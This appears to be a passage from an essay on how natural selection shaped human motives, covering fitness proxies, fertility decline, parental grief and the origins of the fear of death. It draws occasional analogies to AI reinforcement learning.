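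The simulations made fitness-based rewards more workable than they would be in people, because the agents' fitness rose every time they ate, which gave them immediate feedback. A person's fitness doesn't rise with every meal, and no sense organ measures it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) discusses the idea that rewards in animals derive from homeostatic set points, the levels at which a body keeps things it can measure, such as its temperature. By contrast, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding simulated agents directly for the amount of shared genetic material in their environment. This is possible because the program has access to every agent's genes. Even then, the researchers found that fitness was not straightforward to compute and had to devise a formula for it.

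### Tastes that make up for ignorance

Samuelson and Swinkels studied the same problem without simulations. In their model, a person makes one decision, such as whether to take a risk to get food. She will survive and reproduce with probability p if she takes the risk and q if she doesn't. She has a noisy signal of each probability and must interpret both signals by the same rule, because genes can't supply a different rule for every situation. Reproducing is worth 1 to her, and eating is worth some amount y in itself. Selection adjusts y until people reproduce as often as possible.

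If a person perfectly interpreted the signals about what would help her reproduce, she would do best with no taste for food itself. She would eat only because she understood that eating would help her reproduce, and she would reproduce more successfully than someone who enjoyed food for its own sake. If she sometimes misreads the signals, a taste for food can correct her mistakes.

In one of the paper's examples, her chance of reproducing with the food, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she observes it exactly. Her chance without the food, q, is always one third, but her signal of it is uninformative and also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the two options look equally good to her, p is one half on average, so accepting the food is actually better by one sixth. The best taste for food is y = 1/3, which raises her chance of reproducing from 50% to about 52.5%.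 Knowing q would raise it to 55.6%, so the taste recovers less than half of what she loses by not knowing q.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a taste reflects how badly people misjudge the value of something rather than how valuable it is. They point out that people who like sex, and know what leads to it, don't need a separate taste for courtship. The mistakes that matter are the ones people make when they are close to indifferent, since a small change in taste can't alter any other decision.

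People may make different mistakes in different settings, which could explain some kinds of temptation. Cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. A hunter who thought a trip was too dangerous was often right, because hunters could learn about local dangers. But someone who thought they could safely leave available food uneaten might be wrong, since famine can follow many years of plenty. Selection could therefore have made food more tempting when it is in front of people. If so, the weight of food in a proxy bundle depends on what food is in front of them.

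Rayo and Robson divide the relevant knowledge differently. A long history of selection has established that food is good for people, but only the individual knows where to find it today. Suppose the best amount of something to do or eat is uncertain. Call the estimate that selection has built in s, and the individual's own estimate t. The best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is higher if the inherited estimate is more precise. A person will make this choice if their utility is

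U = y − [λ / (1 − λ)](x − s)²

where y is the number of offspring and x is the amount chosen. The second term makes it unpleasant to stray from the inherited estimate. If the two estimates are equally precise, λ is 0.5 and the term has a weight of 1. If λ is 0.9, the weight is 9. As the inherited estimate approaches perfection, offspring drop out of the person's concerns altogether.

This is one possible way to combine the two kinds of information. A person could instead be born knowing everything that selection had established, or have a utility function that prescribed the right action in every circumstance. Rayo and Robson think that neither alternative is realistic, and that humans may have ended up with tastes by historical accident. They claim only that the arrangement was best for hunter-gatherers, and note that it may not be best now that people have contraception.

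The people in both models generally still care about offspring, as well as food and other things. The models therefore explain why people enjoy eating, but not why a man who could have hundreds of children by donating sperm doesn't bother. The lack of a concept of IGF may explain why. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that people can want reproductive success as such, but Pope argues that nobody could want IGF before they had the idea.

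*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), by Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, models the form that rewards should take. It treats happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options, with a limited range and too little precision to register very small differences. Suppose someone can distinguish only ten levels of happiness. If the scale runs from 0 to 10,000 calories, meals of 2,100 and 2,900 calories feel the same. If it covers only what is available today, say 2,000 to 3,000 calories, the difference is obvious. Rayo and Becker conclude that selection would favour a moving benchmark, based on a person's own past and on how their peers are doing. Robson and Samuelson (2010), in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, similarly argue that selection may have favoured overestimating how much we will enjoy what we choose.

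Rayo and Becker assume that more of the thing being measured means more fitness, so they don't explain why people want food or wealth in particular. But if they are right, getting more of a proxy doesn't make people happier for long. For example, a promotion loses its appeal once colleagues have been promoted too.

### When the best choice depends on other people

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a person's success doesn't depend on what others do, but it often does. Suppose parents who want as many grandchildren as possible have some spare food to give to either their sons or their daughters. If 60 women and 40 men in the next generation have 120 children between them, each woman has two on average and each man has three, so helping sons looks better. But if enough other parents think the same way, there will be 60 men and 40 women, and helping daughters would have been better. Each set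 of parents has to predict what the others will do, while the others are trying to do the same.

The goals that best promote fitness can also change as a population evolves. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. When agents evolve together, each agent's behaviour affects the others' fitness, so their reward functions keep evolving, with no clear stopping point.

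Fitness depends on what others do, which makes it very hard to maximise, but people could still want to maximise it, just as chess players want to win. A fitness maximiser who couldn't work out the best strategy could copy successful neighbours or follow custom. Pursuing a proxy such as status doesn't remove the difficulty, since gaining status also depends on what others do. But status provides faster feedback, because people usually find out within days whether they have offended someone, while the effects on fitness take a generation to appear.

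A better argument comes from game theory and doesn't depend on ignorance. Suppose one hunter proposes how to divide ten kilos of meat, and another can accept the offer or refuse it and let the meat rot. If the second hunter is known to care only about getting as much meat as possible, the first can offer one kilo and expect him to accept. If he is instead known to get so angry at unfair offers that he refuses anything below four kilos, he will be offered four. His anger gets him three more kilos because he would act on it even if that left him with no meat.

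Economists have modelled how selection can favour motives such as anger when other people can recognise them. A fitness maximiser could pretend to be angry, but would have a reason to give in once an offer was made. In some models, selection can favour such motives even when they are hidden, if people with similar motives tend to meet. Samuelson and Swinkels's finding that a fully informed person does best by caring only about descendants therefore doesn't apply when people respond to one another's motives.

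### Were the proxies good enough?

Selection may have built in proxies because, in ancestral conditions, pursuing them led to much the same behaviour as pursuing fitness and took less thinking. The capacity to think has drawbacks, and Samuelson and Swinkels mention the energy that human brains use, the danger that babies' large heads pose to mothers, and the years that children take to develop. One commenter on So8res's post suggested that organisms evolve to reach useful behaviour with as little computation as possible.

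Selection can also easily make small changes to tastes. If people who like meat slightly more have more children, the taste will get stronger, however complicated the reason they have more children. Building in knowledge of nutrition would take many more changes. Samuelson and Swinkels remark that even our rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and would probably be less useful than our tastes.

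Selection doesn't stop when a trait works reasonably well, so "good enough" can't fully explain why humans didn't evolve a stronger desire for descendants. If that desire had given people a 5% advantage, and a mutation for it had been available, it could have become nearly universal in a couple of hundred generations. So either the desire would have added very little to the existing proxies, or no suitable mutation arose. The first is plausible in a world without contraception, where wanting a child and wanting sex usually had the same result. The imagined grandchild counter suggests that a stronger desire would still have helped, but nobody has measured how much.

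### How selection would act on a proxy bundle

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) contrasts evolution, which optimises for the single objective of reproductive fitness, with organisms, which have to balance several objectives whenever they act. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model which balance selection would favour. Their model is about AI agents that have to choose between completing a task and following a rule, but the mathematics applies to anything that reproduces and inherits a way of resolving such conflicts.

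In an animal version of the main example, members of a lineage can be bold or cautious. Boldness pays off in 80% of generations and caution in the other 20%. Everyone faces the same conditions, as in a drought. Those who chose correctly leave a fixed number of copies of themselves, and the others leave none. If everyone is bold, the lineage dies out in the first generation that favours caution. It grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members are bold and 20% are cautious. Each member then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an animal that is always bold succeeds 80% of the time. So even with perfect information, selection may not favour individuals who maximise their own expected number of offspring.

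Brennan and colleagues then compare ways of making the choice. One multiplies a fixed weight for each objective by what is at stake, and makes the action with the higher score more likely. Another learns separately in each kind of situation, by counting how often the environment has rewarded each action there.

If an agent gives an objective any fixed positive weight, raising the stakes eventually makes the agent almost certain to pursue it, even in situations where the environment never rewards doing so. In a simulation with 144 situations, 60 of them of this kind, the best possible fixed weights reduced a lineage's growth per generation by about 7%. With learning, the reduction was only about 0.5% after 20,000 generations. Learners did worse at first but overtook lineages with fixed weights after about 1,260 generations, when they had met each situation about nine times. Brennan and colleagues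 show that fixed weights have the same flaw with any number of objectives.

The weighted sum of proxies works in much the same way. If status has a fixed positive weight and no upper limit, some amount of it will outweigh the life of one's child, even if nobody who accepted that trade ever left descendants. The model implies that selection would favour people whose priorities depend on the situation and who refuse some trades whatever they are offered. So if people behave as though they maximise a bundle of proxies, its weights should vary with the situation. Such a bundle would be more like Turner's shards, whose influence depends on what has activated them, than like a plain sum. But a sum in which the value of each proxy levels off might avoid the problem, because no amount of status could then outweigh the child's life. Brennan and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover every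 way of combining objectives into a single score.

The exact proportions in the model depend on strong assumptions. If everyone shares the same conditions only half the time, and otherwise each individual's luck is separate, the best share of bold animals rises from 80% to 88%. If luck is always separate, all of them should be bold. The model also doesn't fit humans exactly, because human children aren't copies of one parent and people who make a wrong choice often still have children.

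A bigger problem with applying the learning result to people is that genes carry no record of which action the environment rewarded, whereas the learners in the model find this out after each generation and pass it on. Selection could produce the same average behaviour without any learning if the population began with a wide enough range of inherited habits, but only for situations that kept recurring. In new situations people have to learn from what they can observe within a lifetime, which is mostly pleasure, pain and other people's reactions, so the priorities they learn can only be as good a guide to fitness as those signals are.

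## Whether choices about children track fitness

Decisions about having children are a good place to check how well people's priorities track fitness, because few other choices affect it so directly.

A fitness maximiser would have whatever number of children led to the most descendants in the long run, and would use contraception only when another birth would lower that total. On the first view, contraception should greatly reduce births, because people want sex and love their children but have no general aim of reproducing. On the proxy-bundle view, families should shrink when children get in the way of status or when helping a child succeed becomes more expensive. If people learn their values within a lifetime, the number of children they want should depend heavily on what the people around them reward and admire. All three views imply that most parents will care deeply about the children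 they have.

All three can accommodate small families, so fertility figures are a better test of whether people maximise fitness than of what they pursue instead. Women averaged 6.1 children in a sample of 70 populations that did not deliberately limit births, and 2.6 in 70 that did. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average had fallen from 3.3 in 1990 to about 2.3. The average was below 2.1, roughly the number needed to replace each generation, in more than half of all countries.

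### Could fewer children mean more grandchildren?

Parents with a small family may still have maximised their fitness. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that a "Darwinian demon" that reproduced as fast as possible would not succeed in the real world. Its young would compete for food and care, and many might die or fail to reproduce. Biologists call this the quantity–quality trade-off, where "quality" means the offspring's ability to survive and reproduce.

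The ornithologist David Lack argued that selection favours the clutch size that gives the most young the parents can feed on average. He tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) recount in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. When other researchers repeated the experiment with many species, enlarged broods sometimes produced the most survivors. One reason selection can still favour smaller clutches is that raising extra young affects the parents beyond that season. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that year but were less likely to survive and breed again, so they did worse over their lifetimes.

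An invented human example shows what researchers look for. Suppose that if a couple has n children, each child goes on to have 3 − 0.4n children. The couple's grandchildren then number

n(3 − 0.4n)

which comes to 4.4 for two children, 5.4 for three, 5.6 for four and 5.0 for five. A fitness maximiser would stop at four. If real people maximise fitness, the number of descendants should likewise rise and then fall as family size increases, with the peak near the size that people choose.

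In *Differential fitness costs of reproduction between the sexes*, Penn and Smith (2006) studied 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895. Parents who had more children, or had them faster, were less likely to survive, and the harm was greater for women than for men. In Quebec in the 17th and 18th centuries, couples who conceived moderately quickly after marriage had more descendants several generations later than those who conceived fastest.

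Growing up in a large family rarely seems to have harmed children so much that having few would have increased their parents' fitness. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of small-scale farmers and historical populations, which generally found that children in larger families were more likely to die. But only one study found that the parents with the most births ended up with fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat smaller families. Children worked from an early age, and grandparents and other relatives helped raise them. Parents could also do little about some of the main causes of death, such as infectious disease, so concentrating their efforts on fewer children might not have saved many.

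These studies could underestimate or overestimate how much an extra child harms its siblings. Richer parents can afford both more children and better care, which hides the harm. Parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, which makes it look as if large families cause deaths.

Competition between siblings is clearest where children inherit land or livestock. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where families passed down the land, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it. Parents in societies with such inheritance usually favoured some heirs over others instead of having fewer children. Our ancestors may therefore have had little need for a mechanism that made them want small families, apart from spacing births.

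In 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with more than 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether modern parents get more grandchildren by having fewer children. They found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes, but not enough additional children to make up for their parents' lower fertility.

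### Four generations in Sweden

The Albuquerque study covered only men and only two generations of their descendants. Some theorists had argued that having fewer children might eventually lead to more descendants, if inherited wealth allowed later generations to have larger families. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, using unusually complete records. They started with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929 and used Swedish registers to find their descendants up to the end of 2009.

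People from small families did better at school and work. People whose parents had seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower, and family incomes 0.21 lower, than people whose parents had one or two. The advantage of a small family was greatest when the parents had high-status occupations. It continued into the next two generations but shrank, with family size explaining an additional 2.0% of the variation in education among the cohort, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

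Having a small family did not lead to more descendants. It did not improve later generations' chances of surviving to 16 or marrying by 40, or lead them to have more children.

To compare long-term success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and summed the results. A grandchild expected to have 1.2 more children, for example, contributed 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The total rose in a nearly straight line with the cohort member's number of children and did not level off even for the largest families. The number of children that maximized fitness was therefore far above the average of 1.7.

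The number of children correlated with this estimate of fitness at 0.84. This is partly because people with no children can't have grandchildren, but that doesn't easily explain why the relationship is linear. For a couple with two children to gain nothing by having four, each of the four would have to leave only half as many descendants as each of the two. The Swedish records contain no sign of a reduction close to that size.

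The study is observational, so it could have missed some of the disadvantage of having more children. For instance, healthy people might have more children and also pass on their good health. Goodman and colleagues found the same straight-line relationship whether or not cohort members' parents had high-status occupations, so class differences don't explain the relationship. They counted only direct descendants, but inclusive fitness also covers help to relatives. A childless aunt could make up for each child she didn't have by enabling her siblings to raise two more. About a quarter of the cohort had no children, including those who died young, and it seems unlikely that many of them helped their relatives that much.

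The cohort came from one region of Sweden, which has a generous welfare state. But the results agree with those from Albuquerque and with other studies of wealthy countries that followed families for less time. They are strong evidence against the idea that modern parents have small families because this maximises their fitness.

### Status, sex and births

In many pre-industrial societies, richer or higher-ranking men had more children. If this were still true, the desire for status would be a good proxy for fitness.

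In contemporary urban societies, people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of selection. Vining found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and noted that sociobiologists tended to cite this group in support of their theory.

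Later evidence is less uniform. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used military conscription tests to compare brothers, which removes many differences in family background. Men in the lowest category of ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest category had 0.14 more. In Goodman and colleagues' cohort, men whose parents had low-status jobs also had fewer children than other men, mainly because more were childless. An American survey from 1994 found that men with higher incomes had more biological children, while women with higher incomes had fewer. The relationship therefore depends on sex and the kind of status, and it can reverse within a generation. In wealthy countries it is usually too weak for status to be an effective way to get descendants.

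In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) studied men's status and fertility using a representative sample from French Canada. The men's status did not correlate with how many children they had. Pérusse also estimated how many children they might have had without contraception, based on how often they had sex. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. Pérusse concluded that higher-status men would have had substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

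If so, seeking status still brings men more sex, as it did for their ancestors, but contraception can prevent the children that would have followed. The first two views would predict this, and it fits the rarity of sperm donation, which brings a man neither sex nor status. However, 62% is unusually high for a study of this kind, and larger American surveys from 1989 to 2000 found a much weaker pattern. Men with higher incomes reported somewhat more frequent sex, but those with more prestigious jobs did not. The same amount of sex can also lead to different numbers of conceptions, so its frequency is only a rough guide to how many children a man would have had without contraception.

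### Why did families shrink as people got richer?

People have fewer children once they have more food and money, even though they could raise more. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, attribute this to a mismatch between inherited mechanisms and modern economies.

Human foragers need many years to learn to get difficult foods, and hunters don't reach their peak until their thirties. Kaplan and colleagues think selection therefore made parents sensitive to how much their children would gain from further investment. Parents would keep feeding and teaching a child as long as it helped enough, then put their effort into the next one. Women's bodies also adjusted the number of births. A well-fed woman was more likely to conceive, and breastfeeding delayed the next pregnancy. Since foragers' wealth was mostly food they soon ate, a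 family with more food would tend to have more children without planning to.

Money doesn't affect ovulation in this way. Someone who is already well fed won't become more fertile after a pay rise. Schooling and training, on the other hand, keep paying off for a long time, so parents who invest until the benefits tail off may invest an enormous amount in each child. On this theory,

number of children = resources for children / investment per child

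Suppose a family has 12 units of resources and considers 3 enough for each child. It can raise four children. If its resources double to 24 but the amount it considers enough for each child rises to 12, it will stop at two, even though it loves its children no less.

People also spend longer on their own education and on finding a suitable partner. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that those who start having children late may have fewer than they want, because conceiving becomes harder with age. In the past, unplanned births would have made up for some of these shortfalls, but contraception now prevents many such births. Low fertility is therefore partly involuntary, and a woman who has one child may have wanted more.

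Surveys of American families and the Albuquerque men supported many of the theory's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they did some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses and that they needed more direct evidence on why people delay having children.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder agree that modern people behave as though ever more investment in each child will pay off. But if pre-industrial parents seldom limited births in order to invest more in each child, today's parents are not simply continuing an old strategy under new conditions. They also suggest that people may have fewer children mainly to advance their own careers. This would explain why many people accumulate money and qualifications but have no children, which concern for children's success can't explain. In the proxy bundle, the weight on a person's own status may matter more than the weight on their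 children's success.

Another explanation relies more on culture. People copy the habits of prestigious people, and Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think this includes how much to invest in children. Among foragers, someone who copied a respected hunter would often have had more food and more surviving children. Today the most prestigious people often spend many years in education and have small families, so someone who copies them may do the same, even if it brings no economic benefit.

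A related hypothesis is that a society's norms about having children depend partly on whom people talk to. Relatives have a genetic stake in each other's children that friends and colleagues lack, so they may be more likely to encourage one another to have them. For most of human history people lived mainly among kin, but in modern societies many of their conversations are with non-relatives. Even if relatives are only slightly more encouraging, the difference could change a society's norms over many conversations and several generations.

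The timing of the decline fits this kind of explanation fairly well. Kaplan and colleagues note that births began to fall in France at the beginning of the 19th century, but only between about 1880 and 1920 in most of the rest of Europe. Britain industrialised before France, so if wages and schooling alone explained the decline, British families should have shrunk first. The reversal Vining described between 1935 and 1960 is also a problem for any theory in which higher status leads steadily to fewer children. But economic conditions also changed in those years, so neither case rules out the mismatch theory.

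If parents respond only to costs and benefits, those who face the same costs should have families of similar size, even if they have different acquaintances. If they copy others, family size should vary with the people they know. Researchers have found that when women start families and how many children they have tend to vary with what other women in their social networks do. Part of this pattern may not come from copying, because people often choose friends who resemble them. But women who expect to invest more in each child also have fewer, as the mismatch theory predicts.

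Culture and mismatch can also work together. The tendency to copy prestigious people may be an adaptation that no longer raises fitness. Copying a professor's small family would then be a mismatch, like eating too much sugar. Culture can change the number of children people want within a few decades, which suggests that selection left this number largely open to learning. Supporters of the third view would expect this. The other views are compatible with it, but someone who describes people as maximising a bundle with fixed weights would have to explain why the weight on having children changed so fast.

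### Grief and care for kin

People may have few children and still care about them in ways that selection shaped in detail. The main evidence in Yudkowsky's *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* is a 1989 Canadian study of grief by Crawford, Salter and Jang. They asked adults to imagine the deaths of children of different ages and judge which would cause a parent the greatest loss. Imagined grief increased with the child's age until just before adolescence and then declined.

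Crawford and colleagues compared this curve with reproductive value, the number of children that someone of a given age can expect to have in future. If many children die young, a ten-year-old has a higher reproductive value than a newborn because the ten-year-old has already survived the most dangerous years. Reproductive value falls in adulthood as people use up their fertile years. In modern Canada almost all newborns survive, so reproductive value rises little during childhood. It rose much more among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, because many of their children died.

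The grief curve correlated at 0.64 with Canadian reproductive value and at 0.92 with that of the !Kung. Yudkowsky considers this a clear illustration of the difference between a hidden motive and an adaptation. He argues that if Canadians were secretly calculating their children's reproductive prospects, their grief should match Canadian conditions. Instead, it appears to match conditions like those in which grief evolved.

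He also defends using imagined grief. A parent can't save a child who has already died, but the thought of losing a living child can make the parent more careful. Imagined grief may therefore be closer than real grief to what selection acted on.

The result is weaker evidence than its correlation suggests. The 221 participants made the average grief curve more precise, but the correlation has only as many data points as there were ages in the study. Two smooth curves that both rise in childhood and fall later will correlate strongly whatever the reason. Participants might have thought a ten-year-old's death was worse than a newborn's because the parents had known the child longer, and worse than a 40-year-old's because the child had more of life ahead. They could have learned both ideas from other people. The !Kung are also only one foraging society, and their death rates may not be typical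 of our ancestors'.

The comparison with Canadian data is still informative, because its result would be hard to explain if people tracked fitness under current conditions. Researchers would need to compare societies with different ideas about childhood and death to tell whether the pattern of grief is inherited or learned.

Ko, Pick and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in 27 societies about what they consider important in their social lives. Participants generally ranked caring for family and keeping a long-term partner highest, and finding new partners fairly low. Students, single people and men valued finding a partner more than others did, but even they considered caring for kin more important. People with strong family motives tended to report greater well-being, while those more concerned with finding a mate tended to be more anxious and depressed.

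People reported these priorities themselves, and some may be embarrassed to admit caring more about dating than about their mothers. The associations with well-being don't show what causes what, since lonely people may both be unhappy and want a partner. But the ranking is consistent enough to count against the crude view that people's evolved motives are mostly sexual. It fits the entries for children's success and family in the proxy bundle. A fitness maximiser would care for kin too, but would differ from people in what it did about relatives who don't exist yet. Someone may put family above everything else and still stop at one child, because they are devoted to that child and to the parents and siblings they already have.

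### Is selection now favouring the wish for children?

Tekofsky's prediction that people who want children for their own sake will come to predominate is broadly sound. It requires that some of the differences in how many children people have are genetic, and that the advantage lasts into later generations. There is evidence for both. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) reports on a study of twins born between 1915 and 1929 and their offspring. Twin studies estimate genetic influence by checking whether identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins. The study found that genes linked to having more children were also linked to having more grandchildren, which agrees with the straight line in Goodman and colleagues' results.

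A short calculation gives an idea of how fast family size might change. When the trait under selection is the number of children itself, its average should increase in each generation by

h²V / m

where m is the average number of children, V is the variance, and h² is the share of the variance due to inherited differences. Suppose the average is 2, the variance is 2, and a quarter of it is inherited, which is about what the twin study estimated. The average would then rise by 0.25 × 2 / 2 = 0.25 children per generation, and would take four generations, or roughly a century, to go from two to three. This assumes that nothing else changes and that the inherited differences last.

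Other conditions usually do change. The parents of the Uppsala cohort had 3.2 children on average, but cohort members who had any children averaged only 2.3. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because larger families had more chances to have a baby at the hospital in those years. Even so, changed surroundings reduced family size in one generation by much more than selection would probably raise it. Different genes may also affect family size under different conditions. A variant that makes people careless with contraception would have had no effect before contraception existed, and would stop mattering if everyone used a long-lasting method.

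It is also unclear whether selection is acting on the wish for children. Goodman and colleagues cite consistent evidence that it favours people who have their first child earlier, in both traditional and modern societies. An American study with detailed medical data found selection for shorter women with lower cholesterol and blood pressure. In Iceland, gene variants associated with longer education became slightly rarer among people born between 1910 and 1990, because their carriers tended to have fewer children and have them later. Someone might start a family early because they long for a baby, because they left school at 16, or because they don't plan ahead. Selection could favour any of these tendencies and produce the same birth records, but Tekofsky had only the longing for a baby in mind.

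Having children earlier doesn't necessarily help a family line. In the Swedish data, descendants of high-status parents had their first child later than others but had about as many in total. If each generation is too small to replace the last, a line that reproduces younger but has no more children shrinks faster.

To test Tekofsky's prediction directly, researchers would have to ask young people how much they want children, then wait to see how many they have. They would also have to estimate how much of the difference in that desire is due to genes rather than upbringing, since parents who love having many children may pass that on by example.

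## Where the fear of death comes from

People can't learn to avoid death by dying, because rewards and punishments in reinforcement learning change later behaviour, and a dead person has none. Natural selection works against people who die young, so it should favour those who avoid death, but a genome has to build this avoidance into a brain that doesn't yet know what death is. Christiano gave the fear of death as an example of a desire that innate rewards explain badly, and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't explain it directly either.

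### Turner's argument

Turner starts from the claim that people have to learn the concept of death. The brain's model of the world is probably in its outer layer, the cortex, which Turner thinks starts out more or less random and organises itself through experience. If so, a newborn has no group of neurons that represents death. One forms later, but the genome couldn't specify its location in advance. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person, and the layout of functions in the brains of people born blind is very different from that in sighted people's.

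To make people fear death itself, the genome would need to specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death. But it can't do that without some way to locate the concept of death in the brain. A programmer who wanted an AI to value trees would have the same problem, because nobody knows before training which part of the network will represent trees.

The genome can reach the senses more easily, because signals from the eyes and skin arrive at predictable places. It could, for example, connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina. Turner infers that the genome specifies fairly simple things, such as these detectors, a reward system and the general way the brain learns, and that the fear of death has to develop from them. Any feeling about one's family, a cheating partner or someone's higher status would have to develop the same way.

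Turner doesn't claim that the genome can't possibly reach such concepts. Turner first put the chance that it does so for several interesting kinds of thought at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old debate about why chicks peck. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz attributed pecking to innate forces, but a critic, Lehrman, pointed to research by Kuo that traced it to movements chicks make inside the egg. This is weak evidence about the fear of death, because chicks still reliably end up pecking, and genes might lead people to fear death by an equally indirect route.

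### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller called this an argument from failure of imagination. Thousands of genes interact to build a finger, and no scientist can trace the whole process. Nobody concludes from this that genes can't build fingers, immune systems or mate preferences, so Miller saw no reason to think they can't build a fear of death.

Miller added that animals have many adaptations for staying alive. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. In Miller's view, such features encode a fear of death in the body, whether or not the animal has any idea of death.

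Turner agreed that selection made people afraid in situations where death is likely, and denied only that the genome can specify a circuit for the *thought* of death. Turner imagined a frog learning that a certain kind of undercurrent is deadly. If the undercurrent has no distinctive look or feel, selection may be unable to give frogs an inborn fear of it. A biologist would find the frog well adapted to many other dangers and wouldn't notice the missing fear.

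The two turned out to agree on most points. The spiders and prey animals in Miller's examples respond to dangers they can see, as Turner would expect. Mate preferences are harder for Turner to explain, because they attach to categories that people have to learn. But sex involves touch, smell and pleasure, which the genome can use to steer that learning. A person's own death provides no such signals until it is too late to learn from them.

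### Could the genome find the concept?

Several commenters suggested ways round the problem. One suggestion was that the genome could identify a concept by rough examples. If it contained the equivalent of ten pictures of trees, a circuit in the developed brain could look for the neuron that responded most strongly to all of them. For death, the clues might be that it follows serious illness and pain, that it resembles dreamless sleep, and that people who die can no longer do anything. These clues would only have to fit death better than any other concept, so it wouldn't matter if some people believed in ghosts.

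Turner replied that many of these clues are also learned concepts, and just as hard for the genome to locate. Another participant thought that if such a mechanism existed, children would become averse to death as soon as they learned about it, but adults often have to explain to them that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. The commenter conceded that the fear of death might derive from other fears, but still thought genes could link some of those fears to abstract ideas.

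Imprinting is a real example of an inborn response becoming attached to something learned. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that keeps moving nearby, which is nearly always a parent. As it follows, it learns what its parent looks like, and then follows only the parent. If a human or a glider is there at the right time, the chick will become attached to that instead. Turner accepts this, but points out that the chick starts from something it can see.

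Another commenter thought the genome didn't need a way to search the cortex for concepts. Animals had systems for regulating hunger and responding to threats long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those systems will do. When people imagine a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, the older threat system reacts, and they plan to stay away. Turner granted that the original argument should have discussed these older systems, but knew of no good evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

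The fear of death may not require such access. The thought of dying often includes pain, suffocation or a fall, and if those are unpleasant to imagine, so is death. The same would be true if, as Byrnes proposes, the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as events. This seems the most plausible of the suggestions, because it explains how an abstract idea can frighten people without a detector for it.

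### Three accounts of the fear

One account is that selection produced a fear of death itself, somehow linked to the concept of death. Another is that people inherit fears of particular dangers, such as heights and very loud noises, and extend them by learning. People may inherit even less than a fear. Some researchers now think people inherit a tendency to notice shapes like snakes and spiders, which helps them learn more quickly to fear these animals.

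The third account treats survival as an instrumental goal, one that people have because it serves their other goals. The participant who mentioned children compared dying to having an arm turn into a balloon animal. Selection can't have prepared anyone for that, but people can work out that they wouldn't like the results. In the same way, a woman who wants to see her daughter grow up can work out that she has to be alive to see it. In Jacob Cannell's more general version, people's main drive is to be able to do things, and death is the state in which they can do least. On this view, people are terrified of death as soon as they learn about it from others.

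The accounts make different predictions:

| | Fear of death as such | Fears of particular dangers | Survival as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Infants** | No fear until they understand death, then fear without being taught | Some fears long before they understand death | Fear once they understand what death would prevent |
| **Animals** | Fear of death only in species that have the concept | Fear of dangers in species that lack the concept | Avoidance of death as such only in species that can foresee it |
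| **Suicide** | Fear remains even in people who want to die | Fear of pain and injury remains | The wish to live weakens when other goals seem out of reach |
| **Self-sacrifice** | People must overcome a strong fear | Depends on how frightening the danger looks | People accept death for something they value more |

All three could be partly right, since someone can be afraid of heights and also want to live long enough to finish a book.

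### Children and animals

Small children need constant supervision because they have so little fear of the things that could kill them. Between the ages of about five and seven, most children in industrial societies come to understand that death is permanent and happens to everyone. In *Did Human Reality Denial Breach the Evolutionary Psychological Barrier of Mortality Salience?*, Varki (2019) suggests that people can't fully understand their own mortality until they understand that others have minds like theirs, an ability that is well developed by five or six. Any fears that appear before a child understands death can't depend on the concept, which supports the second account. Fear that appears later is harder to interpret, because the other two accounts both predict that it begins when a child understands death.

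Children also learn different things about death. In CARTA's *Awareness of Death and Personal Mortality* (2017), a set of abstracts from a symposium on human origins, the psychologist Paul Harris describes how children come to see death both as the biological end of life and in religious terms, and increasingly hold both ideas together as they get older. If people value survival only as a means to other things, someone who expects to rejoin their family after death should fear it less. An inborn fear of death itself might depend less on such beliefs.

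Varki thinks all animals probably have genetically wired reactions to the risk of death. Only a few, such as chimpanzees, elephants, whales and crows, seem to be aware that another of their kind has died, and nobody knows whether any of them understand that they will die too.

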